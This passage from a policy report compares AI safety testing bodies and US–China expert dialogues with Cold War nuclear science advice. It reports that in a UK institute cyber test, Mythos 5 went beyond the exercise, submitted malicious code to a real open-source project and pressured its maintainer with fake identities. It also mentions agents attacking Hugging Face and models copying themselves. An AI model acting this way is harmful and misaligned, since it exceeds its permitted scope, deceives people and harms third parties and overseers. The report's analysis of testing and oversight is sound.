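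The institutes differ most from the laboratories of 1988 in how they advise across borders. The British and American institutes have tested models together since 2024, and the network has published shared practices for evaluation, but these are friendly governments. CAISI is also officially charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. A Chinese scientist who met its staff could reasonably wonder whether they had come to solve a shared problem or to gain an advantage for their country. The weapons designers who met in Nevada were patriots too, but their governments had sent them to check a limit in a treaty that both had already signed.

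### Executive Order 14409

The US government gave the most sensitive testing to an intelligence agency, the NSA. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to assess how well AI models can attack computer systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Other officials, including the director of NIST, are consulted on the design of the process.

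A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, so it would be adequate if companies allowed the full period. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was good at helping someone make a biological weapon but poor at hacking would not qualify.

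The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for this work. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret more than a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

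Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI companies, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

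Lincoln Laboratory came out of Project Charles, the air-defence study of the early Cold War, so this would revive an old arrangement. The proposal would take time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days.

The order does not name the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, although it lets the agencies in charge bring in others. The laboratories already take part in AI testing in other ways. The Energy Department belongs to TRAINS, a group of federal agencies led by CAISI that tests AI for national security risks. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to check what its models reveal about nuclear weapons. Few others could do this work, because judging whether an answer is dangerous can require knowing classified information.

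The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a system that Livermore has also developed, for testing language models and agents in the control of electricity grids. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points to the laboratories' data and their ability to simulate things such as nuclear reactions and weapons effects in great detail. These are strengths in physics and security, but the laboratories are customers of the companies that build frontier AI. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on its classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model.

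### Closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the government decides AI policy. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

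Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain attention and perhaps money. Both could happen. Eisenhower's science advisers also worked from the White House, but they were mostly professors with secure jobs elsewhere, and the president wanted to hear them disagree. CAISSI's staff are civil servants in a small office without a permanent head. The move gives them more political access, but they will lose technical authority if outsiders stop believing that they reach their results independently.

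The centre does have supporters outside the White House. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued in a June letter that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would "only become more critical". OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. A company might support it because it wants competent safety testing, or because it prefers voluntary testing to a regulator with binding powers.

### The British test that reached real people

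In late July 2026 the UK institute compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. In ten of the runs, an AI agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run.

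In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

The episode shows that the institute has considerable technical capacity. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and its staff stopped every run within an hour. They told the people affected and published an account that embarrassed their employer. They also began looking for earlier cases, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

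The institute had run the test itself, so its staff could read the records of every run, whereas METR had depended on OpenAI for the records of the attack on Hugging Face. When it published its report, the institute still could not say for certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. It planned to keep investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and to have METR carry out an independent review.

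The institute was also at fault. The agents' actions began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. Errors in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agents within its limits, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

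Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic traced four incidents involving Claude to tests that one outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had given it access.

Weapons laboratories had accidents too. At Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each received a fatal dose of radiation while handling a plutonium core, and afterwards the laboratory began running such experiments by remote control. The British institute is making a comparable change, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The victims at Los Alamos were mostly in the room and knew roughly what they were risking, whereas the maintainer of an open-source project did not know that he or she was part of a government test.

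### Is it a weakness to test what others make?

The designers at Los Alamos could explain why a bomb had failed, change the design and test another one. The British researchers can establish that Mythos 5 attacks under certain conditions, but they need Anthropic's records and help to learn which part of its training produced the behaviour. They also see only the models a company chooses to show them. Skill also fades without practice, and someone who has never trained a frontier model may not know which problems its developers have learned to hide or work around.

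This is a real loss, but the history of the laboratories also shows what can go wrong when the people who build a technology also judge it. Agnew and Batzel were the best-informed people Carter could have asked about the stockpile, but a test ban would have ended much of their laboratories' work. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. An AI safety institute has no model of its own to sell or defend, and its staff don't lose bonuses if a release is delayed.

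It can also put competing developers' models through the same test, which no developer does routinely. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models only once. The British institute ran seven models on the same two networks in one exercise and found that one model caused nearly all the trouble. For a minister deciding about a particular model, this comparison may be more useful than knowing how to build one.

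Institutes that are independent of AI developers still depend on their goodwill. The British and American institutes work by invitation, and a harsh verdict could make the next invitation less likely. Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to provide access, and even its powers depend on the European market. It has much less power over a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California, as OpenAI did with the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

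## How do Chinese AI scientists reach the state, compared with Soviet academicians?

Soviet scientists had few ways to reach their leaders, but a leader who took their advice could act on it within weeks. Chinese AI scientists have more formal routes into government, and warnings that people could lose control of AI now appear in Communist Party publications. So far these warnings have changed official language much more than they have changed the rules Chinese companies must follow.

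### Why a closed state can act quickly on advice

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, explained the Soviet pattern by how the state organised power. In a centralised state, a few leaders make the important decisions, and outsiders rarely get access to those leaders. But if an expert does persuade them, no independent legislature or press can stop the policy. In an open state like the United States, experts can take their case to Congress, government agencies, newspapers and the courts, so most of them get a hearing somewhere. They then need a coalition broad enough to win, and their opponents can use the same routes.

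Experts also need an opportunity to influence policy, such as a new leader or a failure that has discredited the old policy. Evangelista applied the argument to Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. He also drew on Nina Halpern's study of economic policy experts in China, another one-party state.

### How academicians reached the Kremlin

Soviet academicians' most regular route to the state was the Academy of Sciences, whose senior officers dealt directly with the Party's Central Committee. This route was also a means of control, since even a trip to a scientific meeting needed a decision near the top of the Party. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat wrote to Alexander Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva on the technical disputes in the test-ban talks. Three weeks later the Academy's president asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation,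 and the request went before the Party's Secretariat on 23 February. Evangelista found the letters in the Party's archive.

Weapons work gave a few scientists more direct access. In 1958 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, flew to Crimea to ask Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev met him but refused.

Other Soviet academicians had personal ties to the country's leaders. Evgeny Chazov, a cardiologist who co-founded an international physicians' movement against nuclear war, treated several of them. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Academy's institute for the study of the United States, advised several general secretaries.

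Scientists who took a disagreement outside these channels risked severe punishment, which gave their colleagues good reason to keep objections private. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was removed from secret work in 1968 after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed for almost seven years. The Academy never expelled him, but many of its members signed letters denouncing him.

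### Velikhov, Gorbachev and the seismic stations

Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and a vice-president of the Academy, knew Mikhail Gorbachev before Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. From 1983 he also led a committee of Soviet scientists who opposed nuclear weapons and met regularly with American colleagues, including Frank von Hippel.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a ban. Extending the Soviet moratorium could not answer this objection. Von Hippel and Velikhov proposed to answer it by letting American scientists put seismometers close to the Soviet test site.

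Velikhov hosted a workshop on the idea in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The agreement provided for three seismic stations near Semipalatinsk and three near the Nevada test site, which scientists from both countries would run together. By mid-July an American team had equipment working at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. *Pravda* reported on 15 July that Gorbachev had met an international group of scientists who wanted to end nuclear testing.

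The first recordings came only seven weeks after the agreement. For decades Soviet officials had suspected that foreign instruments on their territory were a cover for spying, and the military remained wary of Western visitors to its sites even after Gorbachev had accepted inspections in principle. A group of private American citizens got in because Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, who alone could overrule those objections.

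The US government had less to do but was less consistent. It needed to grant export licences, give Soviet scientists visas and permit stations on American soil. Evangelista notes that senior officials mostly disliked the project, but their views had little effect because middle- and low-level staff made many of the decisions under standard rules. Sensitive equipment was exported fairly smoothly, but there were problems with routine visas.

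The military still kept some control. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations therefore measured how well the local rock carried seismic waves and how quiet the sites were, but not the Soviet tests themselves.

Velikhov also did not have to persuade Gorbachev to want a test ban, because the moratorium had begun months before the agreement. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 probably made Gorbachev keener on the moratorium and the stations. Velikhov and his American partners gave Gorbachev a practical way to pursue a policy he already favoured, much as Hans Bethe's panel had done for Eisenhower.

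### What the scientists lost when the state opened

From 1989 the Soviet Union had contested elections, a livelier parliament and a much freer press. Scientists could now campaign openly, but Evangelista found that they had less success getting their policies carried out. Their best route to influence had been through one powerful man, who was now losing power. Military officers in the new parliament defended testing, and weapons designers gave interviews in its favour. American supporters of missile defence also found Russian partners, who had previously had little chance to make such contacts.

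Mass protest grew more important. In Kazakhstan, a movement against the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site drew huge crowds, and in 1990 Moscow agreed to close the site. The movement had no effect on American testing, so Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington to protest at the White House.

The Americans who had worked with Velikhov had to wait for their own government to change. Evangelista gives von Hippel and two NRDC staff members, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, much of the credit for Bill Clinton's 1993 reversal of the Reagan and Bush policy on testing. That was seven years after the first station opened in Kazakhstan, and by then their Russian counterparts had lost much of their influence.

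### Chinese routes to policy

According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, academics have more say in AI policy in China than in the United States. They fill the government's advisory bodies, whereas business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. But executives can still meet the country's leaders. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks of the company's release of its R1 model in January 2025.

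The most senior audience for Chinese AI scientists is the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, who invite lecturers to "collective study sessions". Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, lectured at the first session on AI, in 2018. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass human thinking. He and his co-authors argued that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan takes the paper as an early sign that influential scientists were considering such risks. But because the lecture came before the paper, it isn't evidence that the Politburo heard this argument from Gao.

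Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second AI session in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

Much of the detailed work happens in expert committees. The standards body TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which first met on 31 March 2026 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agent safety, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as mainly about near-term risks, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. But the report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and it proposes eight new standards. Legal scholars reach the state in a similar way, by writing draft AI laws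 that officials may borrow from or ignore.

A Chinese committee on AI safety may be concerned with something other than loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for keeping politically sensitive material off the internet. China's early AI rules required "*anquan* evaluations" mostly for that purpose.

State-backed laboratories give experts another route to the state. The Shanghai AI Laboratory studies dangerous capabilities and publishes policy papers alongside its technical work. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory tested models using Inspect, the British institute's software. It is closer to a weapons laboratory than a university department is, but companies build China's best-known frontier models. Chinese leaders don't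 depend on their AI safety advisers the way Soviet leaders depended on Kurchatov and Sakharov to build their bombs.

### Four experts and what their access proves

The strongest claims about influence concern four people. Most of the public evidence comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) and from Sheehan.

| Expert | Documented | Inferred |
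|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner | A public letter of praise from Xi for his scientific work | That Xi has heard, and accepts, his warnings about AI |
| Xue Lan, scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | That his committee's language shaped Xi's |
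| Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua | Presented CnAISDA abroad as China's AI safety institute | That current leaders consult her on AI risk |
| Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs TC260's working group on AI safety | That the group will set demanding rules on loss of control |

Yao has the most scientific prestige and gives the starkest warnings. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent AI gathering, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", so officials must at least know what he thinks. But a letter praising his science is weak evidence that the president accepts his view of extinction. The evidence for Velikhov's access to Gorbachev is much stronger, and includes a specific decision that followed from it.

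Xue's possible influence can be traced through documents. In 2021 his committee published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023, and Xi repeated the point in July 2026. The committee's text came first, so it could have been the source. But Party leaders had said for years that AI must be "controllable", apparently meaning that China should control its own technology. They may have adapted that slogan, or taken the idea from the international debate that followed ChatGPT.

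Fu is a diplomat, so her role is closer to Arbatov's than to Velikhov's. In February 2025 she wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper that the great AI powers should cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about releasing powerful ones. Her position suits China's open-weight developers, though she may hold it sincerely.

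Zhou's position may have the most practical effect. At the 2024 conference he argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. He now leads a committee whose standards companies may have to follow, and its vice-chairs come from state security and testing bodies. If the standards eventually require tests for loss of control, outsiders will be able to read them, unlike private advice to a president.

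### CnAISDA

These experts also created a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was launched alongside an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in 2023, several Chinese groups had tried to become the national equivalent. Some opened institutes in Beijing or Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so the government did not have to choose between the competing groups.

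CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in late 2025. It mainly represents China abroad, and some of its members test models under their own names. An official of the state planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it, though its exact connection to the government is unclear. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

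Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but suspect that the government supported it chiefly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, the experts gained a platform because their aim happened to fit one of the state's. Velikhov had gained his stations in a similar way, though he obtained physical instruments rather than just a platform.

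At the 2025 World AI Conference, CnAISDA hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). The association also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek had signed the original but was missing from the new version.

### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he said AI must always remain under human control and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) interprets the speech as an offer of open AI to developing countries and a criticism of American export controls. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in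 AI era* (Ma, 2026) describes his presence as a sign that AI had become central to China's geopolitical strategy. His attendance raised AI's political rank, but safety was only part of his message.

Concordia AI released its 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* report three days before Xi spoke. That September, its *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI, and later covered version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework.

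In November, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a much blunter warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

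The essay cites Xi and the World Bank and names no scientist, so the passage may not have come from Chinese scientists, although Gao had used the same term, "intelligence explosion", five years earlier. Qing's warning also followed months of Chinese coverage of the attack on Hugging Face. Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which discussed that attack on Qiushi's website in July, quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun on the risk, but no Chinese researcher. Foreign experts and an American accident may have done as much as domestic advisers to bring the idea into the Party press.

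The essay's proposals are also milder than its warning. Qing wants better monitoring and emergency response, and firm limits that AI must not cross, but says little about what those limits would be. Qing recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay does not propose limits on training powerful models.

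### Has adoption at the top led to quick action?

Xi has concentrated power in his own hands, and he endorsed human control of AI in 2023. By Evangelista's reasoning, strict AI rules should have followed soon after.

Policy changes have come slowly. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. China later added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A standards body also issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies.

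The Chinese state can move much faster when its leaders want a rule. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by July 2023 China had a regulation on generative AI, aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. The delay in making rules on loss of control therefore probably reflects priorities more than slow administration. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that the risk exists but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to arise soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Xi has adopted a principle so broad that almost any policy could satisfy it, whereas Gorbachev approved seismic stations at specific sites.

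### Are these experts only messengers?

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. A foreigner who hears a Chinese expert call for cooperation may therefore be hearing official policy. Some experts repeat that policy closely. After the attack on Hugging Face, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Guangming Daily that in the age of AI "not developing is itself the greatest insecurity", which is almost word for word a Party slogan that Sheehan reported in 2024. She added that neglecting safety would also make development hard to sustain.

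The official message also changes with the audience. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. But a warning about American AI can serve the state's interests, as when Zhong used the loss of control at OpenAI to criticise America's market-led policy.

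Scientists do have some room to disagree, however. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed superintelligence with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily published the conversation (*Superintelligence development*, 2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry", which fits badly with the slogan Xiao repeated. Editors still printed it, which shows that the Party tolerates this much disagreement. A scientist who criticised the Party's own use of AI for censorship or surveillance would run a much greater risk.

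A Soviet scientist could carry messages for the state and also change its policy. Velikhov campaigned against American missile defence, as his government wanted. He also brought American scientists to Semipalatinsk, and in 1989 a laser laboratory linked to his institute admitted American visitors, who found that the laser was far weaker than the Pentagon had suggested. A government that wanted only propaganda would have had little reason to overrule its own generals and open secret sites. Official approval of such experts is also useful to foreigners, because a scientist whom the leadership ignores cannot deliver concessions.

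Whether experts' foreign contacts lead the state to do something it would rather avoid is a better test of their influence than what they say abroad. China might, for example, let foreign specialists examine a leading model before its release, or publish a serious safety failure at a Chinese company. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but there is no public evidence yet that China has made a concession as large as the Soviet Union's acceptance of the seismic stations.

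Outsiders in 1986 could not have documented Velikhov's private influence either. Evangelista interviewed him in Moscow in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and used Party records that had been closed for decades. Yao or Xue may also have more influence than the public record shows. But foreigners knew about the stations at Semipalatinsk within weeks, long before the Party records were opened.

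## What have unofficial US–China dialogues and joint statements achieved?

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have signed public statements on AI risk with foreign scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. These statements are easier to trace than anything the three may have told Chinese leaders in private. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on one measure that experts promoted, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not adopted the prohibitions that IDAIS scientists proposed.

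### From Ditchley Park to Beijing

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Their co-conveners were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series.

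The first statement came out just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also recommended red lines, limits that no AI system may cross, but did not say where to draw them.

In March 2024, the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, where participants agreed on red lines for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* gives five examples. Geoffrey Hinton signed this time, as did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

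| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally capable system, without explicit human approval and help | What counts as approval |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction | Easier than with which other tools |
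| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How much harm is serious |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How anyone would detect this |

The first red line has received the most study. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) builds on it but finds the criteria for meaningful human approval unclear. This leaves room to dispute the results of an experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. They concluded that the models had crossed the red line. A sceptic could answer that the models had human approval, because the researchers had told them to copy themselves.

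In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without human direction. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on how much harm counts as serious. Nuclear negotiators avoided this kind of dispute by setting the limit at 150 kilotons, although they still argued about how to measure yields.

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Slashdot's press summary, *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interprets their presence as tacit endorsement of the meeting. Officials can be enthusiastic about a statement that requires no immediate action from them, so this is better evidence that the scientists had access to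 officials than that the officials agreed with them.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, held the third dialogue in Venice in September 2024. It dealt with how to enforce the red lines. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the resulting statement, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory from a leading American AI company. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

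The signatories first asked each state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing in advance on "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger a response. States could refuse market access to those that did not comply.

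The second proposal was a safety assurance framework. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to present a safety case that convinced the scientific community. States could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved it. Auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. METR did not have such authority in 2026, when it had to agree with OpenAI on which questions to investigate.

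The third proposal was for global funds to pay for safety and verification research. Researchers would look for ways to check safety claims made by developers and eventually by other states, including states' declarations of large training runs. The signatories wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

Futurism objected that the Venice statement was much clearer about remedies than about the risks and how they would arise. The signatories could point to the Beijing red lines for a list of dangers, but neither text explains how a model would come to seek power, the step that sceptics such as Yann LeCun doubt.

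In July 2025 the series moved to Shanghai, where the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner. Earlier statements had mostly warned about future systems, but the signatories now wrote that some existing ones "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and gave examples. They again called for safety assurance and asked for red lines that inspectors could verify. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

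IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, among the Shanghai signatories. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety working group of the standards body TC260, attended but is not listed as a signatory.

The fifth dialogue, in the first half of 2026, produced the London Declaration, which focuses on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists its priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and improving their evaluation. The signatories presented the cyber threat as a warning of what could follow in biology and, later, from systems that escape control. They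 published the declaration before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Most leading developers are missing from these statements. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed at any of the first four dialogues. Bowman did sign in Venice and Shanghai, and Chinese companies such as Zhipu and StepFun have each had a signatory. The scientists were therefore designing safety cases largely without the people who would have to write them or who would first know that a model was near a threshold.

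### Brookings, Tsinghua and other private meetings

IDAIS meets partly to publish what its participants agree on. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a quieter dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. Most participants are security experts, not AI scientists. They had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

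Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the American and Chinese teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept the talks discreet, partly to give their governments the confidence to discuss the subject directly. Colin Kahl, who recently led the American delegation, had been under secretary of defence for policy under Joe Biden (his account appears in Brookings, 2025).

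Much of the work has been on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions each government had already published and did not try to write shared ones. This is slow, but it can prevent a worthless agreement. In 2018, for example, China defined the autonomous weapons it wanted to ban as ones that nobody could switch off once started. A treaty with that definition would ban almost nothing an army would want to build.

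The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had also agreed by April 2024 that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle that November. The United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022, so the experts did not originate it. They may have helped Washington learn that Beijing would accept it, but no public record shows this.

Other groups meet less regularly or on narrower subjects. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days that three Americans spent in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss how people might lose control of AI. Steven Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff and Mark Beall in the Pentagon. Karson Elmgren works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They spoke at two conferences and talked privately with researchers, company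 staff and officials. Kelly presented a method for spotting early signs of a loss of control, which borrows from how intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack.

The eighth round of a U.S.-China dialogue on the digital economy took place in Beijing in October 2025. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the dialogue included people from industry and covered semiconductors, a topic that IDAIS statements mostly avoid.

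### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

At the opening of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The lead organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit.

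This campaign reached company scientists whom IDAIS had not. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton signed as individuals. Zhipu signed as a company, under its international name, Z.ai. Yao, Xue Lan, Bengio and Hinton also signed.

The organisers attracted this range of signatories by not asking them to endorse any particular red line, though they give examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Pachocki's signature therefore does not commit him to the Beijing limit on AI that improves itself, which could conflict with OpenAI's goal of automating AI research.

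Governments have not yet announced such an agreement. They had a chance to discuss one in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*).

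### Did the red lines reach governments?

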